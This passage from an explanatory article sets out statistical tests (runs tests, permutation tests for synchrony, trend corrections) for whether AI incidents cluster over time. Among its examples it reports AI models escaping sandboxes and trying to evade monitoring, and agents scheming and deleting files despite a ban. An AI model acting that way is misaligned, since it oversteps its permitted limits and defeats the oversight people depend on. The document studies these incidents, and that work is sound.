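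The test can also miss regular cycles. Suppose a developer has two incident months, then two quiet months, and repeats this for two years. The sequence has 12 runs, the average for 12 ones and 12 zeros is 13, and the p-value is 0.42. *Autocorrelation*, the correlation between a sequence and a copy of itself shifted by a chosen number of periods, reveals the cycle because months two apart always have opposite symbols and months four apart always have the same one.

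Testing for autocorrelation with a shift of one period is almost the same as using the runs test. If the number of ones is fixed, each additional pair of neighbouring ones removes two changes from the sequence, apart from small differences at the ends. Agreement between the two tests therefore adds very little evidence beyond the result of either one.

### The hot-hand dispute

The best-known dispute about tests of this kind comes from basketball. Many players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University, most of whom took 100 shots each from a distance at which they were expected to make about half. The tests, including one based on the number of runs, gave no significant evidence of a hot hand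 for the players as a group. The researchers concluded that the belief was a cognitive illusion, which was the consensus for about three decades.

Their main test compared each player's success rate after three hits in a row with the rate after three misses in a row. On average, players did 3 percentage points better after hits, but the difference was not statistically significant. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) later showed, in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, that a player with no hot hand is expected to do worse after hits on this measure.

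Three tosses of a fair coin show why. Six of the eight possible sequences contain at least one toss that follows a head. The proportion of heads among those tosses is 0 for THT, HTT and HTH, 1/2 for HHT, and 1 for THH and HHH. The average of these six proportions is 5/12 rather than 1/2 because each sequence counts equally. HHH has two heads that follow a head, but it counts no more than HTT, which has one tail that follows a head.

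For a player who takes 100 shots and has a constant 50% chance of making each, the expected difference between the two success rates is −8 percentage points. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias player by player, the average difference in the 1985 data rose from 3 to 13 points, with a p-value below 0.01.

The runs test doesn't have this bias if it compares the observed number of runs with the distribution over all possible orderings, but it had low power in the 1985 study. Miller and Sanjurjo note that a single hit is only weak evidence that a player is hot. Suppose a player alternates between long hot spells with a 60% success rate and long cold spells with a 40% rate. In both kinds of spell, the chance that two successive shots have the same result is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A difference of 20 percentage points in the success rate therefore raises *s* only from 0.50 to 0.52. By Ritzwoller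 and Romano's approximation, a test on 100 shots would detect it about 11% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a developer whose monthly incident probability alternates between long spells at 0.4 and long spells at 0.6.

Ritzwoller and Romano reanalysed the 1985 data by reshuffling each player's shots, a method that also avoids the bias. Tests based on only the previous shot still found no significant evidence across all players, with p-values of about 0.15. Two tests based on the previous three shots gave p-values of 0.042 and 0.004. Much of the evidence came from one player, who began with nine misses and later made 16 shots in a row soon after missing 15 of 18. Without this player, only one of eight tests remained significant at the 0.05 level.

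The dispute has narrowed but hasn't ended. Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, calls the discovery of the bias brilliant but still believes the hot hand fallacy is real. Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, acknowledge that the reversal of the 1985 result relied largely on one statistic and on a data set with too little power to test individual players. So they turned to four controlled shooting experiments, including one with repeated sessions six months apart.

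Real games would provide many more shots, but under less uniform conditions. *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2014), an earlier version of the study, warns that combining games with different opponents, teammates and states of health can produce clusters without any hot hand. Players make their second free throw about 2 percentage points more often if they made the first. When Miller and Sanjurjo allowed for differences between games, the gap was one point or less in most of the seven seasons they examined. It was not significant in six of the seasons, but it was significant when they combined all seven.

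## Turning the records of several developers into sequences

To turn incident records into a sequence of ones and zeros, an analyst has to decide what counts as an incident, which date to use, how long a period is, when a period gets a 1, and when the record starts and ends. Two reasonable options for each decision give 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences for the same developer. If the 32 tests were independent, each with a false positive rate of 5%, the probability of finding clustering at least once in random data would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The real probability is lower because the sequences come from the same records, but an analyst who tries several and reports the most striking one still has a false positive rate above 5%.

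The analyst therefore has to write down the rules before looking at the dates. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Whose Risks Count?*, which compared 9,001 AI incidents with companies' securities filings. They wrote a codebook first, then had one language model apply it to every incident and a second apply it to a 10% sample as a check. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template for the question itself, which names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, the event to count and the time frame. For example, among AI agents that a given developer runs with internet access, how many break into an outside system per month?

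Anyone who followed the news in 2026 already knows roughly when the disclosures came. Rules written with that knowledge can still be sensible, but a fair test of them would need data from months after they were written.

### What counts as an incident

The tens of thousands of episodes that Mills reported in September 2026 show how much depends on the definition of an incident. They included escapes from sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitoring. Some came from real use and others from internal testing, including exercises in which the companies tried to make their models misbehave. Only some of the attempts succeeded, and most episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies. Only a handful were public at the time, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users.

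If every attempt counts as an incident, the sequence will probably be all ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, its model Claude Opus 5.5 attempted to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of adversarial tests where it could not solve the task any other way. At that rate, a developer that ran 300 such tests a week would have at least one attempt in 99% of weeks. If only confirmed break-ins to other organisations' systems count, most weeks will be zeros. Both definitions are defensible, so an analyst who has seen the dates can pick the one that gives the more interesting sequence.

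### Duplicates, repeats and long incidents

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. Only 29.8% of the incidents had a single report, and the largest had 151. A model classified pairs of reports as describing the same incident or different ones, and a report could join a group only if it matched every report already in it. A looser rule, which required only one match, chained more than 260,000 reports into a single group. The strict rule can split one incident into several. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups.

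A duplicate in the same month doesn't change a sequence of 1s and 0s, because that month is already a 1, but a duplicate in another month can add a false 1. If follow-up articles appear a few weeks after the event, the false 1s will tend to be next to real 1s, and the sequence will look clustered.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed filing repeats of the same failure in the AI Incident Database as "variants" under the original incident's number. This saves the editors work, but a calendar with one date per incident number leaves out the repeats. A single entry can also summarise many events. Mengesha and colleagues found twelve entries about chatbots and self-harm for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms.

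Some incidents have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It isn't clear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. If an analyst gives a 1 to every month of such an episode, one incident creates a long run. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode and any later lawsuits as one incident, and for a runs test it makes sense to score only the month in which the episode began.

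An incident can also involve two developers, for instance when one company's product uses another's model. Recording a 1 in both rows would make the two developers look synchronised because of a single event, so the rules should assign each incident to only one of them.

### Which date to use

Allmendinger and colleagues used the date the harm began for the 4,276 of 9,001 incidents whose records gave one, and the database date for the rest. When both dates were known, the database date was later by a median of 117 days, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 5 to 485 days. The choice of date made little difference to their results, which concerned what companies had disclosed in their filings. It would matter a lot in a monthly sequence, because two incidents from the same week could end up four months apart if only one had a start date.

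Using the same kind of date for every incident is safer, even if this means leaving some incidents out. Some sources, such as California's record of self-driving car collisions, include occurrence dates. A sequence of disclosure dates is also legitimate, but it can only show whether disclosures cluster.

Imprecise dates can distort monthly sequences as well as weekly ones. Allmendinger and colleagues dated incidents to January 1 when only the year was known, and note that this inflates their first-quarter counts. In a monthly sequence, the same rule would put a 1 in nearly every January. An analyst can avoid this by excluding any incident whose date is less precise than the period.

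### Weeks or months

An invented developer has eight incidents in one year, on April 10, April 28, May 15, June 2, June 20, July 8, July 28 and August 14. Consecutive incidents are at least 17 days apart, so there is always at least one quiet week between them. But every month from April to August has at least one incident.

| Period | Periods with an incident | Runs | Average runs by chance | p-value |
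|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 8 of 52 | 17 | 14.5 | 1 |
| Month | 5 of 12 | 3 | 6.8 | 0.015 |

The weekly sequence has as many runs as eight ones can produce, so it shows no clustering. The monthly sequence has all its ones in a single block, and the result is significant at the 0.05 threshold. Both sequences describe the same dates correctly, because the incidents are spread out from week to week but all fall in the middle of the year.

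Using months instead of weeks can also hide clustering. If a developer has incidents in three successive weeks of February, three of June and three of October, the weekly sequence has seven runs and a p-value of 0.0001. In the monthly sequence, the three months with incidents are isolated and the p-value is 1.

Crime researchers have the same difficulty. Cheng and Adepeju (2014), in *Modifiable Temporal Unit Problem (MTUP) and Its Effect on Space-Time Cluster Detection*, looked for clusters in 13 months of crime reports from the London borough of Camden, using daily, weekly and monthly counts. For burglary, each period length gave a different cluster. Four clusters of shoplifting and four of violence appeared at all three lengths, and Cheng and Adepeju suggest that clusters this consistent are the ones to take seriously. The first day of the week also mattered, as one burglary cluster appeared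 only when weeks started on a Tuesday or a Saturday.

The best period length depends on the kind of clustering the analyst is looking for. If a faulty model stays in use for about two months before the developer replaces it, months are a reasonable choice. Weeks or days are better if the concern is that one break-in leads to another within days. The analyst can use a second length as a check, but should choose it beforehand and report both results.

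### When a period scores 1

The usual rule, a 1 for any period with at least one incident, works for a single developer with occasional incidents, but it breaks down when an analyst combines many developers into one sequence. If *m* developers each have an incident in a share *q* of months, independently of one another, the share of months with an incident somewhere is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

For *q* = 0.2 this is 67% with five developers and 89% with ten. This problem is called saturation. Over 24 months, ten developers would leave two or three quiet months on average. With two quiet months, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if both are at the start of the record or both are at the end, just as with two incident months. With no quiet months, the p-value is always 1.

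The remedy is to label each month 1 if its incident count is above the record's median, the middle value when the monthly counts are sorted, and 0 if it is below. If the counts are exchangeable, so are these labels, and the runs test works as before.

Monthly counts are small whole numbers, so several months often equal the median exactly. Penn State's *Test for Randomness*, a page of course notes, puts tied values in the upper half. The University of Saskatchewan's *Non-parametric Tests* discards them. The choice can decide the result. Suppose that several developers together had these numbers of incidents in twelve months:

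3 1 2 2 5 6 4 7 5 2 1 3

The usual rule would give twelve ones. The median is 3, and the first and last months equal it.

| Months equal to the median | Sequence | Runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as high | 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Left out | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Count as low | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 3 | 0.015 |

Leaving out a month in the middle of a record has the further drawback that the months on either side of it become neighbours.

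Median scoring is useful only for busy records. If more than half of the months are quiet, the median is 0, and the Penn State rule puts every month in the upper half. Median scoring also makes duplicates more harmful, since an extra copy of an incident can push its month above the median.

### When the record starts and ends

The eight invented incidents from April to August gave a monthly p-value of 0.015 in a record of one calendar year. If the record covers only March to September, five of the seven months have incidents and the p-value is 0.33. If it covers the full calendar year and the previous one, which had no incidents, the p-value is 0.0006. Adding quiet months makes any block of incidents look more remarkable.

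Quiet months should count only if an incident could have happened in them. If a record includes the year before a developer released its first product, the quiet months in that year will make the later incidents look clustered. The record also shouldn't start with the incident that prompted the analysis. Starting at the Hugging Face break-in, for example, guarantees that the first period is a 1. Stopping when the news dies down causes a similar problem, because it guarantees quiet at the end. It is better to start when the developer's systems came into general use and stop on a date fixed in advance. Comparisons between developers require the same start, end and period length for all of them.

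### Clustering and synchrony

The runs test measures whether one developer's incident periods cluster. It can't detect *synchrony*, which means that incidents at different developers fall in the same periods more often than expected by chance. If two developers both have incidents in January, March, May and so on, each sequence has 12 runs in 12 months, the most possible, although the two sequences are identical. If one developer has incidents every month from January to June and the other every month from July to December, each sequence has only two runs, but their incidents never coincide. A combined sequence for those two would be all ones, so it would show neither the clustering at each developer nor the lack of overlap between them.

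The two properties need separate tests. Both tests below are permutation tests, which rearrange the data many times and check how often the result is at least as extreme as in the real data. They differ in what they rearrange. Here is a small invented record for three developers:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
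| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Testing for clustering over time

This test reorders whole months and keeps the developers together:

1. Count the runs in each row and add them up. Each row has three, so the total is nine.
2. Put the twelve columns in a new order, moving each column as a unit. Developers that shared an incident month still share it.
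3. Count the total number of runs again.
4. Repeat this for every possible order or, in a larger table, for several thousand random ones.
5. The p-value is the share of orders with nine runs or fewer.

Eight of the columns are all zeros and two are all ones. One column has incidents only at A and B, and one has an incident only at C. The columns can be arranged in 5,940 distinct orders, of which 60 have nine runs or fewer across the three rows, so the p-value is 0.010. On its own, each row would have a p-value of 12/220, or 0.055.

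The null hypothesis is that there is nothing special about the order of the data, as *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) puts it in discussing permutation tests for nerve signals. Here the data are whole months, and every reordering preserves the synchrony between developers exactly, so synchrony alone can't make the p-value misleadingly low. A low p-value doesn't identify which developers are responsible for it.

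### Testing for synchrony

To test for synchrony, the analyst moves the rows relative to one another and leaves the pattern within each row intact:

1. For each pair of developers, count the months in which both had an incident, and add up the counts. A and B share three months, A and C share two, and B and C share two, which makes seven.
2. Leave row A where it is. Shift row B to the right by some number of months from 0 to 11, and move any months that fall off the end to the beginning.
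3. Shift row C in the same way, by a number chosen independently.
4. Count the shared months again.
5. Repeat this for all 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of shifts. The p-value is the share of combinations with seven or more shared months.

Seven of the 144 combinations qualify, including the original one, so the p-value is 0.049.

Shifting each row keeps a developer's block of three incidents together, while shuffling the row into a completely random order would break it up. When two blocks meet, they can easily overlap for two or three months, even if the developers' bad spells are unrelated. Shuffling makes such overlaps seem less likely than they are, so unrelated developers would look synchronised too often. It would give a p-value of 0.0017, about 29 times lower than shifting gives, which would be the wrong answer to this question.

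Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, prove that when this method is applied to two series, false positives stay close to the intended rate under three main conditions. Each series must behave the same way throughout the record, the dependence between its periods must fade fairly quickly, and the measure of synchrony must not change much when a short stretch of data changes. Their proof adds a small safety margin to the comparison, but the margin made no noticeable difference in their simulations. Neuroscientists use similar comparisons to see whether two nerve cells fire together, and physicists shift the data from two gravitational-wave detectors to estimate how often both would register something at the same moment by chance.

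The first condition matters a great deal for AI incidents. If several developers have more incidents each month simply because more people use their products, most of the 1s in their sequences will fall late in the record and coincide there.

Shifting also joins the end of a record to its beginning. Velásquez-Roa, Hurtado-Materon and colleagues (2026), in *Rosario*, apply independent shifts to the daily activity of three species of deer, where the join is natural because midnight connects one day to the next. They warn that their method is not meant for data with a true beginning and end, which an incident calendar has. One artificial join matters little in a long record but may matter in a record of twelve months.

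Short records allow few shifts. With two developers and twelve months, there are only twelve ways to line up the rows, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/12, or 0.083. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 20 periods. Many of the shifts also give nearly the same alignment. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that a small shift leaves a slowly changing signal almost aligned with itself, which makes the method impractical for brain recordings shorter than a few minutes. In the table above, the three blocks are within a month of one another in all seven combinations that count as extreme.

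For the two developers with incidents in every odd month, half of the twelve possible shifts line the sequences up perfectly and the other half don't line them up at all, so the p-value is 0.5. Two sequences that alternate this way have an even chance of lining up, so a single record can't show that more than chance is involved.

### Why separate p-values don't multiply

With a p-value for each developer, it is tempting to multiply them. Three p-values of 0.055 have a product of 0.00016. But a product of three numbers between 0 and 1 is usually small, so it isn't a p-value even if the developers are independent. The statistician Ronald Fisher's method corrects for this. It adds up the logarithms of the *m* p-values,

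$$T=-2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i$$

and compares *T* with a chi-squared distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. For three p-values of 0.055, the combined p-value is 0.008.

This still assumes independence. Suppose all three developers have the same sequence, perhaps because every incident came from software they share. The second and third rows then add no information about clustering over time, and the correct p-value is still 0.055. Reordering whole months gives this answer because the total number of runs is always three times the number in one row. Fisher's method gives 0.008 because it counts the same evidence three times. Joining the three rows end to end and testing them as a single sequence of 36 months would have the same flaw.

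Real developers are unlikely to match so exactly, but even partial dependence is a problem. *Multiple testing* (2026) warns that Fisher's method often gives too many false positives when p-values tend to be low together. *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) found this in simulations with correlated tests, where an adjustment called Brown's method restored the intended false positive rate. Brown's method requires an estimate of how strongly the tests are correlated, however, and a few months of incidents are too few to estimate this well. Reordering whole months doesn't require an estimate, because it preserves any dependence between developers within a month.

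### Outages as a contrast

Records of service outages are much better suited to these tests. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) collected 8,189 reports of disruptions at 30 providers of AI and related services from January 2025 to October 2026, and reduced them to 5,868 distinct outages. Most of the reports came from sources such as the providers' own status pages, which often record the time of each update. Wu dates an outage by its earliest reported start, even if the provider only established that time in a later investigation.

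Duplicates are a problem here too. On July 10, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets in a row for a single outage of its Kimi service. An analyst who counted each ticket as a new outage instead of applying Wu's merging rule would get a run of 35 ones in an hourly sequence.

After merging, the registry has 727 outages for Anthropic and 650 for OpenAI over 666 days. That is about 30 a month for each company, so a monthly sequence would almost certainly be all 1s. If outages occurred at random times and at a constant rate, a daily sequence would have a 1 on about 66% of days for Anthropic and 62% for OpenAI. By Ritzwoller and Romano's approximation, a test on 666 days would have about an 80% chance of detecting a weak tendency for each day to repeat the previous day's symbol, with a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.50. Detecting the same tendency in monthly data would take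 more than 50 years.

Outages at different AI companies can also coincide because the companies rent computing from some of the same cloud providers. Wu attributes 27% of the service disruptions with a stated cause to a cloud provider or similar supplier, 20% to a new software release or change of settings, and 19% to too much demand. However, 95% of the companies' status reports give no cause.

An outage is a period when a service stops working properly, usually without any model having caused harm or exceeded its permissions, so it is not in itself a safety incident. Customers notice an outage within minutes, while a safety incident can go unnoticed for months. Clustering or synchrony in outages would therefore not be evidence of the same pattern in safety incidents.

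## A growing incident rate mistaken for clustering

Most AI developers have more users every year and give their systems more to do, so an incident is more likely in a recent month than in an early one. The zeros in such a developer's sequence are concentrated near the start and the ones near the end. The sequence therefore has fewer runs than a random ordering would, even if no incident influences another.

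Suppose two neighbouring months are independent and have incident probabilities $p$ and $p'$. The symbol changes between them with probability $p(1-p')+p'(1-p)$. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, this is about $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.18 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. Adding up the changes over a record of *N* months gives an average number of runs of about

$$E(R)\approx 1+2(N-1)\left[\bar p\,(1-\bar p)-V\right]$$

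where $\bar p$ is the average of the monthly probabilities and *V* is their variance. If the probability never changes, *V* is zero. Any slow drift, whether up or down, makes *V* positive and removes about $2(N-1)V$ runs.

For example, if the probability rises in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.9 over 24 months, its variance is 0.058 and the formula gives an average of 9.8 runs. The exact average is 10.1, compared with 12.5 for a constant probability of 0.5. This shortfall is about one standard deviation, which is often too small for the test to reject the null hypothesis.

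Collecting a longer record makes an analyst more likely to find clustering that isn't there. If the same rise takes 96 periods instead of 24, the shortfall in runs is about four times as large but the standard deviation only doubles, so the average number of runs is now two standard deviations too low.

### The AI Hacking Incidents ledger

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a public list of cyberattacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of having used it. The security writer Daniel Miessler built it from published reports. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), he says that the list has missed some attacks and got others wrong. Each entry is one operation that an AI provider, a security firm, a government or the press has made public. On November 17, 2026, the list had 289 entries: 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177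 for 2026. As the site points out, these are counts of published reports, so they reflect what people noticed and wrote up.

Each entry belongs to one month, which can be when the incident happened or when it became public. The deepfake video call that defrauded the engineering firm Arup is under January 2024, when it took place. Five hacking groups' use of ChatGPT is under February 2024, when OpenAI disclosed all five cases together.

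The calculations that follow are not Miessler's. With a 1 for every month that has an entry, the first two years look like this:

2023: 0 0 0 / 1 1 / 0 / 1 1 / 0 0 0 0

2024: 1 1 / 0 / 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 / 0 / 1

Fourteen of the 24 months have an entry, and the sequence has 10 runs, compared with an average of 12.7 over all orderings. The exact one-sided p-value is 0.18, so there is no significant clustering. Eight months have an entry that the ledger grades as "confirmed", and counting only those entries gives 11 runs, compared with an average of 11.7.

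Now add the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026, and suppose that each of them has at least one entry. The new months are all ones and they follow a one, so they only lengthen the last run:

| Record | Months with an entry | Runs | Average runs by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to December 2024 | 14 of 24 | 10 | 12.7 | 0.18 |
| January 2023 to November 2026 | 37 of 47 | 10 | 16.7 | 0.004 |

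The number of runs in the longer record is 3.0 standard deviations below the average for random orderings, so the test rejects randomness. But the extra months contain no pattern, only a rate of incidents so high that no month is empty. The p-value falls because the test compares the record with orderings in which the ten empty months are scattered over almost four years, while in the actual record all ten come before December 2024.

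The supposition about 2025 and 2026 is probably right. If 80 entries fell at random over twelve months, the chance of at least one empty month would be about 1%, though it would be higher if the entries bunch. One empty month would raise the p-value to 0.016 and two separate ones would raise it to 0.046, both still below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Counting only the attacks in which AI did part of the work itself would make the trend steeper. In all 32 entries for 2023 and 2024, AI only assisted a human attacker. It did part of the work itself in 13 of the 80 entries for 2025 and 79 of the 177 for 2026. A monthly sequence of only these attacks would begin with 24 zeros.

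### More incidents or more attention

A record of incidents may grow because incidents become more frequent or because people report more of them. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London tried to separate the two causes in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). They searched conversations with AI systems that users had shared on X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also count related behaviour as an incident, such as an agent getting around a ban on deleting files, even if the agent hides nothing.

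A keyword search found 3.4 million posts with a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. A stronger model then scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, including 112 about one agent that deleted a user's emails, the researchers had 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. There were 65 in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase.

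Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise in incidents with two measures of attention over the same two windows. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450. Posts that mentioned AI together with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold. If incidents had grown only as fast as the posts that passed the first filter, there would have been about 112 in the last 32 days instead of 319.

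So a general rise in talk about misbehaving AI can't easily explain the increase. The share of posts with good evidence still rose roughly threefold. Models may have become more inclined to scheme. Several new agents and agent frameworks also came out during those months, so people may have been running more agents for longer. Users may also have learned to post full screenshots instead of just complaining, which would increase the number of well-documented incidents faster than the number of posts. The researchers acknowledge that changes in deployment or reporting could account for the result, and they have no count of the conversations in which a model could have schemed and didn't.

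The paper's main significance test compares the daily counts in the first and last windows by rank and gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹². This is very strong evidence that the later days had more incidents, but it doesn't show whether incidents came in bursts. A runs test on the same days wouldn't distinguish a rising rate from bursts. At ten incidents a day there are hardly any empty days, so an analyst would have to score each day as above or below the median. Most early days would fall below it and most late days above it, so the test would probably reject randomness even if each day's count were independent of the others.

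### Testing within short windows

The simplest remedy is to test stretches of the record short enough for the rate to stay nearly constant. If the rate rises steadily, a window half as long covers about half of the rise, so the rate's variance within it is about a quarter as large. For the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 over 24 months, the formula gives a shortfall of 2.7 runs in the whole record but only 0.3 in each half.

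In the ledger, 2023 has five runs, compared with an expected 6.3, and a p-value of 0.28. 2024 also has five runs, the most possible with two quiet months, so its p-value is 1.

It's better to combine the years in a single test. The analyst shuffles the months of 2023 among themselves, does the same for 2024, and counts the runs in the whole 47-month record each time. There are 495 × 66 = 32,670 distinct orderings, since the months of 2025 and 2026 are all ones and shuffling them changes nothing. These orderings average 10.4 runs, and 54% have ten or fewer. Letting each year have its own rate therefore raises the p-value from 0.004 to 0.54.

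Testing each year separately reduces the test's power. If each month repeats the previous month's symbol with probability 0.7, a test on 24 months detects the clustering 62% of the time, by the binomial calculation used earlier, but a test on 12 months detects it only 31% of the time. Shuffling within years and adding up the runs recovers some of this power, but it can't detect a bad spell that fills a whole year, because every shuffled sequence contains the same bad year. The year boundaries are also arbitrary, since the rate of cyberattacks doesn't change on January 1.

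### Scoring against a trend

An analyst with monthly counts can fit a trend to them and score each month 1 if its count is above the trend and 0 if it's below. This extends median scoring by replacing the median with a sloping line. The runs test then checks whether months above the trend tend to cluster.

A least-squares line through the ledger's 24 monthly counts for 2023 and 2024 rises by about 0.12 entries a month. Scoring the months against this line gives 11 ones, 13 zeros and 15 runs, compared with the average of 12.9 runs expected by chance, so there is no sign of clustering. However, January 2023 scores a one, meaning unusually busy, even though it had no entries, because the line is slightly below zero there. An exponential curve would avoid this problem.

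Scoring months against a trend has another problem, even if the analyst knows the true trend. The method is meant to give every month the same chance of exceeding its expected count, but counts are whole numbers, so that chance jumps around when the expected count is small. If entries arrive independently, a month with an expected count of 0.3 has a 26% chance of exceeding it. At 0.9 the chance is 59%, because a single entry is still enough, and at 1.1 it is 30%, because it now takes two. The jumps shrink as the counts grow, so the method suits a record with dozens of incidents a month better than one with two or three.

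### Dividing by exposure

If incidents increase because people use AI more, it seems natural to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) do something similar for frontier AI in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents. They construct an index of incidents and an index of usage, plot the ratio, and check how much it changes when they leave out one or two of the components.

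A runs test needs symbols, not ratios, so the analyst has to turn exposure into a probability. If a developer has exposure $E_t$ in month *t* and an average of *r* incidents per unit of exposure, and incidents are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$p_t = 1-e^{-rE_t}$$

With an average of 0.2 incidents a month per million users, the probability of at least one incident in a month is 18% when the developer has one million users and 86% when it has ten million. The risk per user stays the same, but the sequence goes from mostly zeros (months without an incident) to mostly ones (months with at least one).

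Scoring each month's rate directly as above or below the median works less well. One incident among a million users is a higher rate than five among ten million, so an early month with a single incident can rank above a later month with a real burst.

The harder problem is finding the right measure of exposure. Companies' spending on frontier AI is a poor measure for attacks, because the attackers are not the companies doing the spending, and nobody publishes how much hackers use AI. Trout and colleagues report that this spending grew by more than 300% in 2025, so it more than quadrupled, while entries in Miessler's ledger only tripled between 2024 and 2025. Dividing entries by spending would therefore show attacks per dollar falling by at least a quarter, whether or not attacks had become rarer relative to hackers' use of AI. Spending is more relevant to accidents with a company's own agents,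 though still imperfect. According to the insurance report, the length of the tasks that agents can complete without help has been doubling about every four months, so one user in 2026 may give an agent far more opportunities to do damage than one user in 2024 did.

Dividing by exposure also can't correct for changes in reporting. If growing interest leads journalists to cover twice as many AI incidents while usage stays flat, the ratio of published incidents to usage still doubles.

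### Simulating a new null distribution

Another remedy is to replace the null hypothesis itself:

1. Fit a smooth curve for the probability of an incident in each month. It can come from exposure data or from the incident sequence itself.
2. Generate a sequence by drawing each month independently, with the probability that the curve gives for it.
3. Count the runs, and repeat this several thousand times.
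4. The p-value is the share of simulated sequences with as few runs as the real one, or fewer.

Under the new null hypothesis, months are independent but the rate follows a curve. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, is a natural choice for the ledger. The best fit to the 47 months starts at 0.19 in January 2023, reaches 0.93 by December 2024 and is above 0.99 at the end. Sequences drawn from it average 10.3 runs, close to the ten in the ledger and the 10.4 from shuffling within years, so growth is enough to explain the low number of runs.

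The result depends on the fitted curve. Suppose a developer has 18 quiet months and then an incident in each of the next six. The ordinary runs test gives a p-value of 0.000015. A logistic curve can fit this record perfectly by jumping from 0 to 1 after month 18, so every simulated sequence is identical to the real one and the p-value is 1. The six incidents could be a cluster or the start of a permanently higher rate. No analysis of those 24 months can determine which, but a quiet following year would show that they were a cluster.

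### When the trend follows the clusters

A more flexible curve can remove clusters anywhere in the record. Take the earlier example of a developer with incidents in 10 months out of 24:

0 0 0 / 1 1 / 0 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 0

The record has seven runs and a p-value of 0.012. Each year has five incident months, so there is no obvious growth. Suppose an analyst nevertheless estimates a trend with a moving average, setting each month's probability to the share of incident months among that month and its neighbours. At the ends of the record, the average covers only the months that exist.

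| Trend | Average runs in simulated sequences |
|---|---|
| Constant rate | 12.2 |
| Five-month moving average | 10.3 |
| Three-month moving average | 8.1 |
| Each month's own value | 7 |

Seven runs look less unusual as the trend follows the data more closely. With the three-month average, the probability is 1 in the middle of the longer incident spells and 0 in the middle of the quiet ones, so the simulations reproduce the clusters. About 54% of the simulations have seven runs or fewer, which raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.54. The p-value also rose in the ledger when each year had its own rate, but here the adjustment has removed a pattern that the analyst was looking for.

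Scoring months against a moving average can even make clustering look like alternation. A high count raises the average around it, which makes the neighbouring months more likely to fall below the trend. If monthly counts are large and completely random, about 73% of pairs of neighbouring months will fall on opposite sides of a three-month average, instead of 50%. A random record of 24 months would then have about 18 runs instead of 12.5, and a moderately clustered one could look random.

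A cluster is a temporary rise in the incident rate, so it differs from a trend only in duration. The analyst has to decide in advance how quickly the trend may change. If the concern is a faulty model that stays in use for two months, removing a trend that can change direction only over a year or more will leave most of the resulting cluster in the data. It will also leave the rise in incidents from a two-month surge in adoption, such as one after a popular product launch, and only exposure data for those weeks could distinguish the two.

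## How reporting delays affect the test

Some incidents become public on the day they happen and others years later. In one important case, these irregular delays do no harm to a study of timing. Suppose a developer's incidents follow a Poisson process with a constant rate, which means that they occur independently of one another and are equally likely at any time. Suppose also that each incident becomes public after a random delay that doesn't depend on the other incidents. The disclosures then also follow a Poisson process with the same rate, so a runs test on the disclosure dates will raise false alarms no more often than one on the occurrence dates.

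### Why independent delays create no false clusters

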